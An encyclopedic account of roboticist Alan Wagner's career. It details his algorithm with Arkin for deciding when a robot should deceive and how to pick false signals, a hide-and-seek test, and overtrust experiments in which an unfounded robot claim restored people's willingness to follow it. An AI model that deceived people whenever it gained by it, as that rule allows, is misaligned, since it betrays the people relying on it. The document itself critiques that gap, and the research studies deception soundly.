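# Alan R. Wagner: career and research on robot deception and human trust in robots

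## Education, doctoral work with Ronald Arkin and the robot deception study, to 2010

Alan R. Wagner is a roboticist who studies trust and deception between robots and people. He is an associate professor of aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University and a senior research associate of its Rock Ethics Institute, according to the institute's staff profile, *Alan R. Wagner*. His field, human-robot interaction, is the study and design of how people and robots communicate, cooperate and affect each other.

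Wagner earned a bachelor's degree in psychology from Northwestern University in 1996. He says in Georgia Tech's *About Me* that his interest in robots and artificial intelligence began at MIT's genome center, where he built robotic systems for handling liquids. The curriculum vitae of Wagner (2016) dates that job, at the MIT/Whitehead Institute, to 1998–1999 and describes the machines as platforms for DNA sequencing in the Human Genome Project. He then held two software jobs, one on industrial robots at Speedline Technologies and one on firewalls at Symantec. During this period he also completed a master's degree in computer science at Boston University, in 2001. He moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) for a doctorate in 2002.

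His supervisor there was Ronald Arkin, director of the university's Mobile Robot Laboratory, who bases his robots on models of animal perception and movement and also writes on the ethics of military robots. The two still work together, and the publication list in Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin* includes a joint paper from April 2026. Wagner's first papers with Arkin dealt with communication in teams of scouting robots. They turned to social questions in the middle of the decade, and a paper on social situations they presented at the RO-MAN robotics conference in 2006 won a best paper award.

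### Representing a social situation

Wagner's thesis began with Arkin wondering how he would know whether to trust a robotic advisor, as Wagner (2009) recalls in the acknowledgements of *The Role of Trust and Relationships in Human-Robot Social Interaction*. In the thesis, Wagner instead examined how a robot could come to trust a person. He expressly left aside how a person comes to trust a robot, a question he took up only later, in experiments on emergency evacuation.

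Wagner wanted a theory as well as a working machine. An early Georgia Tech profile, *Alan Wagner*, reports that he regretted AI research's drift from understanding intelligence toward systems engineering, and that he called for repeatable, falsifiable methods in the study of human-robot relations. He chose interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed in social psychology. It describes a social situation by how each party's outcome, defined as reward minus cost, depends on the other's actions. Wagner preferred it to other theories of relationships partly because a computer could use it. A theory based on mutual self-disclosure, for instance, would require a robot to recognize when someone was confiding in it.

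The central tool is the outcome matrix, a table of each party's payoff for every pair of actions the two can choose. Game theorists call this table a normal-form game and usually assume that both players maximize their own payoffs and know each other's. Interdependence theory does not make these assumptions.

In one of Wagner's examples, a robot and a human at a disaster site each choose between rescuing a victim and cleaning up a hazard. If both rescue, the robot's outcome is 9 and the human's is 7. If both clean up, the outcomes are −4 and −3. If the robot rescues while the human cleans up, they are 0 and 1, and if the robot cleans up while the human rescues, they are −3 and −1. The robot can use these numbers to calculate how much its outcome depends on its own choice. Averaged over the human's choices, the robot's outcome is 8 higher when it rescues than when it cleans up. Averaged over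 the robot's choices, its outcome is 5 higher when the human rescues than when the human cleans up, and 4 higher when both choose the same action than when they choose different ones.

Quantities of this kind fix a situation's position on four dimensions, two of which matter for what follows. Interdependence is the extent to which each party's outcomes hang on the other's actions. Correspondence is the extent to which the two parties' outcomes rise and fall together: high for teammates, low for opponents. (The remaining dimensions record whether the dependence is mutual and whether it works through exchange or coordination.)

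Following Kelley and Thibaut, Wagner has the robot first transform the payoffs in the matrix to suit a disposition. It can replace its own outcome with its partner's to behave altruistically, or with the sum of the two to cooperate. It then picks the action with the highest resulting value.

All of this requires the robot to have accurate payoffs for its partner. Wagner's robots keep a partner model with three parts: features for recognizing the person, a list of actions the person can take, and a utility function giving the person's payoff for each pair of actions. When the robot meets its first stranger, it has no information about that person, so it starts with a copy of its own model. It then predicts what the partner will do, acts, observes the result, and corrects the model. In one example, a robot built to assist firefighters predicts that a firefighter will guide it to a victim, since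 that is what the robot itself would do. The firefighter performs CPR instead. The robot adds CPR to the firefighter's list of actions, records an outcome of 4 for the firefighter and 9 for itself, and builds the next matrix from the revised model. It eventually removes actions that the partner rarely takes.

Wagner tested in simulation how inaccurate such a model could be before the robot chose badly, deliberately corrupting the models in 90 combinations of robot, partner and environment. When impossible actions made up 90 percent of the robot's list, it chose wrongly 22 percent of the time. Deleting real actions did more harm, adding about one percentage point of wrong choices for each percentage point of actions deleted. The results suggested that the robot should be slow to discard actions. The method also copies observed payoffs straight into the model, so any error in the robot's sensors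 carries over. Wagner acknowledges this harder problem, which he left unsolved, and offers the algorithm as a starting place.

### Trust as a belief about risk

In his thesis, Wagner defines trust as one party's belief that another will act to reduce the risk the first has taken on. He adapted the definition from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation, and it suited his purposes because every term has a counterpart in the matrix. The trustor chooses between a trusting action, which makes part of the trustor's outcome depend on the trustee's choice, and an alternative. A situation demands more trust when the possible loss is larger or when the trustee is more likely to choose the action that causes it. His standard example is the investor game from experimental economics, in which one player hands over money, the money triples, and the other player decides how much to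 give back.

Two other terms recur throughout his later work. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its abilities or reliability justify. Trust calibration means adjusting a person's trust in a machine to match the machine's reliability.

Wagner found in his thesis that social situations requiring trust are scattered among those that do not, contrary to his expectation that they would occupy a region of their own. A robot therefore cannot tell from the four dimensions alone whether a situation requires trust and has to check the conditions case by case. In a laboratory experiment set in a mock prison, with two containers as cell blocks, a robot that used his method to choose its most trusted partner averaged an outcome of 10.57, compared with −7.24 for a robot that pursued its own best payoff without considering the partner. Wagner set the payoffs himself, so the gap is evidence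 that the method works as designed, but it does not show whether the method would identify trustworthy people elsewhere.

### When deception pays

The deception study applied the same matrices to a robot that gains by misleading someone. Wagner and Arkin presented the first part at a conference in Daejeon, South Korea, in 2009. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, the full journal article went online on September 3, 2010, and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

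In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, a definition they borrow from research on the evolution of animal behavior. It doesn't require intention, so it includes the camouflage of a grasshopper colored like moss. By this definition, a robot deceives when it gives another agent false information or false signals in order to benefit itself. Their running example is a valuable robot at a military base that is about to be overrun. The robot has to hide, and it would benefit from leaving tracks that lead somewhere else.

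Wagner and Arkin derive two conditions from the definition. If the signal is false, the interests of the deceiver and its target (the "mark") must conflict, because otherwise the truth would serve both. For the deceiver to benefit, its outcome must also depend on what the mark does. In the matrix, these conditions mean low correspondence and high interdependence. The algorithm builds the matrix from the robot's models of itself and its partner, calculates the two values, and returns "yes" if interdependence exceeds one threshold and correspondence falls below another. They set the thresholds at 0.49 for interdependence and −0.33 for correspondence and tried the rule on five textbook situations.

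| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

The verdicts match common sense, as Wagner and Arkin intended, since teammates seldom bluff each other and poker players often do. However, the competitive case clears the interdependence threshold by only 0.01, and it would have failed the threshold of 0.66 that the two used in 2009. Chicken, a game of choosing between a safe and a risky action, has the same two values as the trust situation, so the rule as written should return "no". Wagner and Arkin leave the answer open because, they say, it depends on how large the risky payoffs are. They accept that only experiments with people could show whether the rule matches human judgment.

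They also measured how much a robot gains by using the rule. Of 1,000 matrices filled with random numbers, 19.1 percent met the conditions. Simulated agents that deceived only in those cases earned significantly more than agents that never deceived, even when one deception in five failed. The direction of the result was largely expected, since the definition of deception already includes a benefit to the deceiver, and they concede that the experiment may look trivial. It does show that the whole advantage came from less than a fifth of the situations.

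"Warranted" here means that deception benefits the robot. The two conditions alone are not enough, because the robot must also have a false signal that will influence the mark.

### Choosing the false signal

Suppose a robot can hide on the left or the right, and it will hide on the left. Wagner and Arkin score a successful search as +10 for the seeker and −10 for the hider, and a failed search the other way round. The hider starts with this true matrix and calculates the one it will try to make the seeker act on, which Wagner and Arkin call the induced matrix. It finds the seeker's action that would be worst for the hider (searching left), subtracts a constant from the seeker's payoff for that action, and adds a constant to the seeker's payoff for the alternative. With both constants set to 20, the payoffs are as follows.

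| Seeker's action | Hider's true outcome | Seeker's true outcome | Seeker's outcome in the induced matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | −10 | +10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Search right | +10 | −10 | −10 + 20 = +10 |

A seeker acting on the last column goes right and finds nothing.

The hider then looks for a false signal that would produce something close to that column. For each available signal, it estimates how the seeker's beliefs would change, using a Bayesian network, a probability model in which the hider's location causes the clues a seeker might notice. In an example with three corridors, where heat, sound and tracks all point to the right, the network gives a 93 percent probability that the hider is on the right and about 3 percent for each of the other two corridors. The hider multiplies the seeker's payoffs by these probabilities, which makes searching right worth about 9.3 to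 the seeker and searching left about 0.3. It compares each resulting matrix with the induced one and chooses the signal that gives the closest match.

The deception depended on the hider's model of the seeker, and the paper's main thesis was that deception works better the more the deceiver knows about its target. Wagner and Arkin tested this first in simulation, with three corridors and eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision. The hider could ask the seeker up to three questions about its sensors, which the seeker always answered truthfully, and then plant a false heat signature, sound or track. The deception succeeded 78 percent of the time with no questions and 95 percent with three.

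A seeker with no sensors searches at random and misses the hider two times in three, so the hider's baseline success rate is about 67 percent. Seekers with sensors found the hider even less often, because only a seeker that can perceive a false trail can follow one. The result supports the thesis, but the hider obtained its knowledge of the seeker's sensors very easily. In the field it would have to infer them by observation, which Wagner and Arkin put well outside the scope of the work.

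### Twenty games of hide-and-seek

The physical test used two WowWee Rovios, small wheeled robots with webcams. Colored markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot driving past tended to knock some of them over. In a learning phase, each robot drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. The hider, for example, knocked over the red marker on every trip to the center. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove toward one place, knocked over the markers associated with that route, then changed course and hid somewhere else. The seeker looked at the markers, used the records from its own trips to calculate the most likely hiding place, and searched there.

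The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, or 75 percent. All five failures came from driving errors by the hider. In two of them it missed the red marker it was supposed to knock over, and in the other three it accidentally hit a marker that revealed its real position.

With three hiding places, a 75 percent success rate is not far above chance. A seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would miss about 13 times in 20, and would miss at least 15 times in roughly three out of ten 20-trial series. The breakdown of the trials is better evidence that the signal worked when the robot managed to send it. Wagner and Arkin report that the hider produced the wrong pattern of markers in seven trials, two of which succeeded anyway by luck. In the other 13, the pattern was right and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A seeker that guessed would miss all 13 about once in 200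 attempts.

Wagner and Arkin decided against a control condition, arguing that because the field had no established measures, beating a weak control would show only that the control was weak. This concern is fair when comparing rival algorithms, but a robot that drove straight to its hiding place would have been an easy and informative comparison.

The seeker was also easy to deceive because it took the markers at face value and no game affected the next. Wagner and Arkin imposed this second restriction so that the study would not become a contest between learning programs. A seeker that modeled the hider in return might come to suspect the fallen markers, the hider would then have to allow for that suspicion, and so on without end. Wagner and Arkin describe this regress but do not try to solve it. They claim only that the robot trials give a "preliminary indication" that the techniques can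 produce deceptive behavior. Georgia Tech went further and told the press that the results also applied to human-robot interaction because the approach was general, although no human had taken part.

### Reception and the ethical objection

The deception study soon attracted press attention. Wagner counts over 70 articles about it, in outlets including *Science*, *New Scientist* and *The Wall Street Journal*. *Time* magazine ranked the work 13th among its 50 best inventions of 2010. *The Register*, a British technology site, ran a headline about robots "capable of 'deceiving humans'" and credited them to "crazed boffins".

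Wagner and Arkin themselves raise the serious objection behind the alarm, asking why anyone should build a deceptive robot when the same techniques could be used for bad ends. They reply that deception has always had obvious military value, and that others will develop the techniques anyway, so it is better to publish early and draw attention to the possibility. They also argue that the relevant professional bodies should decide, before such machines are in use, what rules their designers should follow. Arkin repeated the call for discussion in the university's press release.

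The reply leaves the decision to others, and the argument that someone will do it anyway would excuse almost any research. It also does not address the algorithm's rule for when to deceive, which treats conflict with the mark as a reason to deceive and gives no weight to the harm the mark suffers. A robot following this rule would need a separate check on whether a deception that benefited it was also permissible, and the paper does not include one.

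Wagner and Arkin suggest peaceful uses for robot deception. A rescue robot might mislead a panicking victim to calm them, or a care robot might mislead a patient with acute trauma to win their cooperation. These deceptions are meant to benefit the person deceived, whereas the rule applies to situations in which the two sides' interests conflict. Wagner and Arkin grant that a helping robot and its patient would not normally be in conflict, but say that exceptions occur. In those exceptions, the robot would be overriding what the patient wants, which is when the patient would most need protection from it. Wagner told Georgia Tech that most social robots "will probably rarely use deception", but called it an important tool for them to have. He returned to the subject in later essays on robots that lie and exaggerate.

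## Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2010–2016: when people trust a robot in an emergency

After his doctorate, Wagner moved to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), the university's applied research arm. He was a postdoctoral fellow there in 2010, a research scientist from 2010 to 2014, and a senior research scientist from 2014, according to his curriculum vitae. In 2013 he won a Young Investigator award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, worth $120,000 over three years, for a formal account of trust between people and robots. The award helped pay for the trust experiments described below.

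He ran those experiments with Ayanna Howard, a professor in Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and Paul Robinette, a doctoral student he and Howard supervised together. Robinette completed his doctorate in December 2015 with a study of how a guide robot's behavior affects people's trust in it during an evacuation.

### Strangers, guilt and falsehood

Wagner also worked on a problem left over from his thesis, in which a robot meeting its first stranger had only a copy of its own model to start from. Between 2010 and 2015 he developed a way for the robot to sort the people it has met into categories and model a newcomer on earlier partners of the same kind. He calls these categories stereotypes, as psychologists do. On his Georgia Tech page he argues that a search-and-rescue robot may need them because it has no time to learn about each person over repeated meetings.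 In his demonstrations the robot learned the categories of firefighter, emergency medical technician and police officer, and used a person's actions to predict that person's appearance. These are easy cases, since people in such jobs wear uniforms to show strangers what they do. In 2012 Wagner wrote a separate conference paper on how stereotyping errors can damage a robot's social development.

The same year he published a survey of robot ethics with Arkin and Patrick Ulam, another Georgia Tech researcher. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe two programs for restraining armed robots. The first, an "ethical governor", sits between the robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any lethal action that breaks a rule drawn from the laws of war. In one simulation a drone finds enemy soldiers inside a zone where it may fire, but the soldiers are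 attending a funeral. The rules protect the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor stops the attack. The second program keeps a running number labeled guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As the number grows, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. (Arkin and colleagues add that the robot feels nothing.)

The survey also restates the rule from the deception study and adds the case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a robot may have to deceive to provide proper treatment. It concludes from examples like this that a robot may sometimes need to deceive to act morally. The governor is roughly the kind of ethical check that the deception rule lacked. The version that Arkin and colleagues built covers only lethal force, but they believe the design would carry over to homes and hospitals.

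Wagner continued to write about falsehood on his own. His book chapter *Lies and Deception* (2014) treats falsehood as a social strategy for robots, and in 2015 he presented a symposium paper titled *The Most Intelligent Robots are those that Exaggerate*.

### A test for situations that require trust

By then Wagner was working mostly on trust. He started by reasoning that if an outcome matrix can represent any interaction, then some matrices must describe situations that involve trust and others must not. The task was to find what distinguishes them.

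In his lecture slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner illustrates trust with the trust fall, in which one person leans back and relies on another to catch them.

| Trustor's action | Partner catches | Partner does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lean back | 12 | 0 |
| Don't lean back | 6 | 6 |

The trustor's outcome depends on the partner only if the trustor leans back. Trust that the partner honors is also worth more to the trustor than not trusting, which is worth more than trust that the partner betrays. A robot can check for this pattern by comparing the numbers in the matrix. The decision to lean back then depends on how strongly the trustor believes that the partner will catch them. A trustor who simply maximizes the expected outcome would lean back here only if they think a catch is more likely than not, because 12 times the probability of a catch must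 exceed 6.

In *Towards Robots that Trust*, a 2015 journal article, Wagner and Robinette checked the conditions against people's judgments about which situations call for trust. The theory needed such a test because the thesis experiments had used payoffs that Wagner chose himself.

A robot may recognize a trust situation without being able to predict what the person in it will do. *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies* (2014), by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, proposes a model of how an evacuee decides whether to follow a robot. The model represents each influence on the decision as an outcome matrix and adds the matrices together, using weights estimated from internet surveys.

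### A guide robot and its first mistake

Emergency evacuation suited this approach because the risk is high and the decision is close to yes or no. The research also had a practical purpose, since robots stationed in a building could direct people to other exits. People tend to leave by the door they came in through, and the crush at a single exit can kill. In his slides, Wagner cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died.

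The group first had to design a robot that evacuees could understand. In studies with 368 participants, people could not work out where to go from the robot's movement alone. A changing sign worked well at close range, and people easily understood a robot with several arms. The later studies used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, with two arms for pointing and signs identifying it as an emergency guide.

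In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), Robinette, Wagner and Howard then tested how a robot's mistakes affected people's trust in it. Online participants twice had to find their way out of a virtual maze under time pressure, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. Some robots led them out quickly, while others took a slow route or stopped before reaching the exit. After a robot performed poorly, 53 percent of participants reported less trust in it, compared with 50 percent in a version framed as an emergency. Reporting trust in the robot correlated with choosing to use it, at 0.745. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a single failure causes a significant loss of trust.

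### When to apologize

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested whether apologies, promises or information could help a robot regain people's trust after a mistake, so that they would follow it in an emergency. Participants, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and paid $2, followed the robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot went either directly or by a roundabout route, through and around another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and gave participants 30 seconds to get out. The robot led the way to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

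In the emergency, 71 percent of the people the robot had guided efficiently followed it, compared with 24 percent of those it had led along a circuitous route. The other groups all had the circuitous robot too, but with a speech bubble above it at one of two moments.

| Words in the speech bubble | When it appeared | Did significantly more people follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | On reaching the meeting room | No |
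| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | On reaching the meeting room | No |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | Yes |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | Yes |
| (empty) | During the emergency | No |

Robinette and colleagues had predicted that timing would make no difference, because only a one-question survey and a short paragraph separated the two moments. They suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because next time may never come, whereas a promise made during the alarm concerns a decision the person is already facing. They advise that a robot wait to apologize until it next needs someone's trust.

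The late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the gap between the two apologies could have been chance. Robinette and colleagues also excluded the 29 percent of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. These exclusions seem to have come from the speech-bubble groups, which ended up with between 25 and 41 people each, compared with 56 and 58 in the two groups without a bubble. So the people who saw messages were probably more attentive than the people they were compared with. Attention cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the group with the empty bubble shrank about as much and did not follow the robot significantly more often. In a later comparison that Wagner presents in his slides, 23 percent followed after an early message and 70 percent after a late one. In two versions with a small survey, 33 and 58 percent followed. He takes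 this to mean that people's short memory of the episode explains part but not all of the timing effect.

The robot had no good grounds for its statement about the closer exit, because the two exits were about equally far away. Nobody checked the statement, and Robinette and colleagues concede that it was "not necessarily correct". They interpret the result as support for giving people relevant information. The result also shows that an unfounded statement from a robot that has just performed badly can restore people's willingness to follow it.

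### The staged fire

The earlier experiments had taken place on a screen, but for the next one the group built a physical version of the guide robot and filled a hallway with artificial smoke. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who received $10 each. They knew they would follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there, and that the researchers were testing the robot's guidance, but nobody had told them about a fire.

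A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It drove efficiently to the conference room for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, but for the rest it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Each volunteer then sat behind a closed door with the article and a survey while the hallway filled with smoke and an alarm went off. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs, was in the other direction.

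Robinette, Howard, Wagner and two colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost.

The group then tested robots that behaved worse on another 16 people. Some saw the robot stop moving and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down. Wagner's slides list five people in the immobilized robot condition and six in the incorrect guidance condition, which leaves five for the broken robot. Most people still followed the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found that people stopped following only when the robot made errors during the emergency itself.

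In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. According to the paper's abstract, most of the six participants did not leave the way they had entered. Gizmodo reported that two squeezed past a couch into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came for them, and two left by the exit they knew. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

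The figure of 26 out of 26 also leaves out four people. Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people started. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the conference room. If those two are counted as not following the robot, the rate is 26 of 28, or 93 percent.

Robinette told the institute that "we absolutely didn't expect this". In the virtual office, a robot that took a roundabout route had kept only 24 percent of its followers. The sample was small, but chance will not explain a difference that large, because 13 followers out of 13 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 100 percent for the true rate. A sample of 26 people is too small to show whether the robot's earlier behavior had no effect or only a modest one.

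### Whom the volunteers were trusting

Wagner's explanation was that people overestimate what robots know and assume that robots never make mistakes. The group also suggested that people came to see the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to obey it under the time pressure of an emergency. According to Motherboard, several volunteers gave the word "emergency" on the robot's sign as a reason for trusting it.

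The paper raises other possible explanations, which the Monitor lists. The volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger. As young university students, they may trust technology more than most people do. They may have been polite, or may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last explanation is hard to dismiss, because the experimenters had asked them to follow the same robot minutes earlier. Two people in the dark-room group waited beside the robot, as one might expect of people waiting for a study to continue.

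Wagner's slides contain evidence on both sides. The volunteers said that they trusted the robot, and they paid attention to it, but they gave the emergency low scores for realism. If they didn't much believe in the fire, the wish to be cooperative subjects explains their obedience better than fear or time pressure does. Few of them noticed the exit sign, so most may have faced only a smoky hallway and a robot offering a way out, rather than a choice between the robot and a marked exit.

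It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, away from the smoke. Gizmodo observed that a volunteer could reasonably have assumed the robot knew where the fire was and had picked the safer door. The robot's getting lost on the way to a conference room was some reason to doubt its directions in a fire, but not a conclusive one. The dark room is a clearer case of overtrust, but only two of six people went where the robot pointed.

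Comparing the robot with other guides would have helped to separate these explanations. In a blog post, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) asked how the robot's authority would compare with that of someone in a hazmat suit, a woman dressed for business or a student who was plainly panicking. If volunteers followed any of these just as readily, the experiment would be about obedience in general. A robot without the emergency sign would have tested the effect of the label. Each volunteer also met the robot alone, whereas in most real evacuations there are other people to follow.

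People in the experiment followed the robot even though they had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. The behavior of online participants had suggested that they wouldn't. This finding is narrower than the headlines it produced, but it matters for robot designers. One of Wagner's conclusions is that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of trust. The result also complicates the apology study, which offered a remedy for a loss of trust that did not appear with a real robot in a real hallway.

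The group wrote that robots that deal with people in danger must either work perfectly or make it clear when they are malfunctioning. Howard said that robots in such situations should be able to reduce people's trust when that trust would harm them. The group had set out to learn whether people would trust rescue robots at all, but Wagner now thought that a more important question might be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much". He and Howard already had money to study this. His curriculum vitae of February 2016 lists a new four-year Air Force grant of $762,830 for systems that actively calibrate a user's trust.

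## Penn State: the aerospace post, the laboratory and robot ethics

In August 2016, six months after the date of that curriculum vitae, Wagner left Georgia Tech to become an assistant professor of aerospace engineering at Penn State. In its announcement, Penn State (2016) linked his research on social relations between people and robots to drones for search-and-rescue and humanitarian missions. Penn State promoted him to associate professor on July 1, 2022, and he still holds that rank in Penn State's *Faculty & Staff Directory* for 2026. (His biography at the Rock Ethics Institute still calls him an assistant professor, but it predates the promotion.)

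The institute supports research and teaching on ethics across the university. It helps fund Wagner's post, an unusual arrangement for an aerospace engineer. It has also given him an audience outside his department, for example through a newspaper column and a colloquium.

### The laboratory

Wagner directs the Robot Ethics and Aerial Vehicles Laboratory (REAL Lab). In its manifesto, he writes that the lab's larger purpose is to advance scientific knowledge and train future scientists and engineers. He advises doctoral students to expect to work about 60 hours a week for four to six years, send him slides on their progress before each weekly meeting, and choose a topic that somebody else cares about. In return, he promises guidance, materials and financial support.

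Wagner's firmest rule forbids faking data. He writes that a grant that produces nothing is far better than one that produces false results. Students must refuse any instruction to falsify research, even if it comes from him, and he compares such an instruction to an unlawful military order.

The lab has drawn researchers from several departments. Mollik Nayyar, a doctoral student, and Vidullan Surendran came from aerospace engineering, Ali Ayub from electrical engineering, and Kasra Mokhtari from mechanical engineering.

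A Penn State profile of Wagner from about 2021 lists his outside grants. The largest, $1.5 million over four years from the National Science Foundation (NSF), paid for work with two colleagues on robots that help to evacuate buildings. Other grants covered the future of construction work, game-theoretic models of social behavior and, from the Air Force, trust in machines. (The profile also gives $360,000 as the three-year total for his Young Investigator award, so the $120,000 in his curriculum vitae was probably the annual amount.)

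In April 2021 he won an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, for a project called "No Time to Explain: Developing Robots that Actively Prevent Overtrust during Emergencies". He told Pick (2021), in *Engineering professor receives NSF CAREER Award to advance robot ethics research*, that he had wanted one since graduate school. The award is worth $500,000 and runs from June 2021 to May 2027, according to Penn State's *CAREER* project page.

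In this project, Wagner follows up on the overtrust seen in the staged fire. He wants to find out which situations, experiences and robot features lead people to trust a robot too much. He also wants a robot to recognize overtrust from what it can perceive of a person, and to correct it during an evacuation with commands and explanations.

The plan includes teaching the robot to assert authority, which is risky because a robot that gives more convincing orders will also be more convincing when it is wrong. It can correct misplaced trust only if it can detect that its directions are unreliable, and a malfunctioning robot may not be able to.

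### Learning from few examples and avoiding risk

Some of the lab's work concerns abilities a robot would need before questions of trust arose. In *Cognitively-Inspired Model for Incremental Learning Using a Few Examples*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) developed a way for robots to keep learning new kinds of objects from a handful of labeled pictures. A fixed neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which the program treats as a point in space. If the point lies close to an existing cluster for that kind of object, the program adjusts the cluster's center; otherwise, it starts a new cluster. *Tell me what this is* (2020), which applies the method to a robot that learns from a human teacher, explains that the robot identifies an unfamiliar object by a vote among the nearest centers. On three standard datasets, the method outperformed, with few examples, a comparison program trained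 on all the categories at once. *Active Class Selection for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) continued this work with Air Force funding.

In *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mokhtari and Wagner had a simulated car choose when and where to drive to avoid crowds. At each moment of a trip, their program multiplied the probability of a collision by the loss it would cause, set at $10 million for every pedestrian within 20 meters. It added these products to get the trip's total risk. They compared 147 combinations of route, day and hour. Using averages from the other trips, the program picked the safest route 98 percent of the time, the safest day 88 percent and the safest hour 72 percent. A separate program then drove the car through the crowds without hitting anyone.

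Mokhtari and Wagner chose the collision probabilities arbitrarily, for lack of accident data. They argue that this does not affect the car's decisions, because the car only compares options with each other. That is true of the $10 million, which multiplies every option equally, but the collision probabilities vary with crowd size, weather, day and time, so different values could change which trip looks safest. The simulated crowds also followed daily patterns that Mokhtari and Wagner had written into the simulation. When they earlier tried to predict the safest hour from real pedestrian data, they succeeded only 19 percent of the time, which they attributed to the narrow range of hours in the data.

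Wagner's theory of trust uses the same concept of risk. In a lecture announced in Georgia Tech's *Trust In Autonomous Systems* (2023), he connected it to aerospace engineering, noting that aircraft, spacecraft and missiles are among the riskiest vehicles in use.

### A robot with several moral theories

In the deception study, the robot's decision to deceive depended only on whether it would gain by it. Wagner and Arkin later studied whether robots should deceive at all, working with Jason Borenstein, an ethicist at Georgia Tech. The NSF gave them $900,000 over three years for the project.

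Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner started from the premise that ethical theories can disagree about what to do. Their 2019 paper, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, gives three examples: Kantian ethics, which judges an act by principles that everyone could follow; utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on overall welfare; and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. A robot that consults several theories needs some way to choose when they conflict.

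The group proposed giving the robot a simulated moral emotion, an internal state representing something like guilt or compassion, to help it choose which verdict to follow. Wagner presented the project in a January 2022 talk, listed in the Rock Ethics Institute's *REI Colloquium* (2022), and suggested that it could influence the design of robot teachers, greeters, therapists and companions.

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues based their robot architecture on cases drawn from different ethical frameworks. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar earlier ones and reusing their solutions. Designers therefore don't have to turn a whole moral theory into rules, but the robot's choices depend on which cases they store and how they measure similarity.

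The emotional component raises a harder problem. A person's guilt may be a response to something that matters morally, but a robot's designers decide what raises or lowers its guilt, so they are still indirectly choosing between the theories.

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts in early 2020 to find out what people consider acceptable. They described two situations that might call for deception. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deceiving them might keep them engaged. In the other, a child is playing the board game Connect Four, and the other player might lose on purpose or let the child cheat. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts answered as each of five ethical theories would require.

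Chen and colleagues then tested whether respondents treated the two situations differently. The table gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

| Basis for the answer | Each made one mistake | Half the pills wrong; five games lost in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 0.0553 | 0.0000 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
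| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

When the older adult and the child were both doing badly, respondents were significantly less willing to accept deceiving the older adult than the child on every basis except social justice theory. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care, which emphasizes relationships and the needs of dependent people.

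The expert results depend on very few people. A p-value of 0.03125 in this test means that six experts answered differently for the two situations, all in the same direction. Chen and colleagues ran twelve tests at the usual threshold of 0.05. After a standard correction for that many tests, only public opinion, utilitarianism and the ethics of care would still show a difference, and only when the older adult and the child were doing badly.

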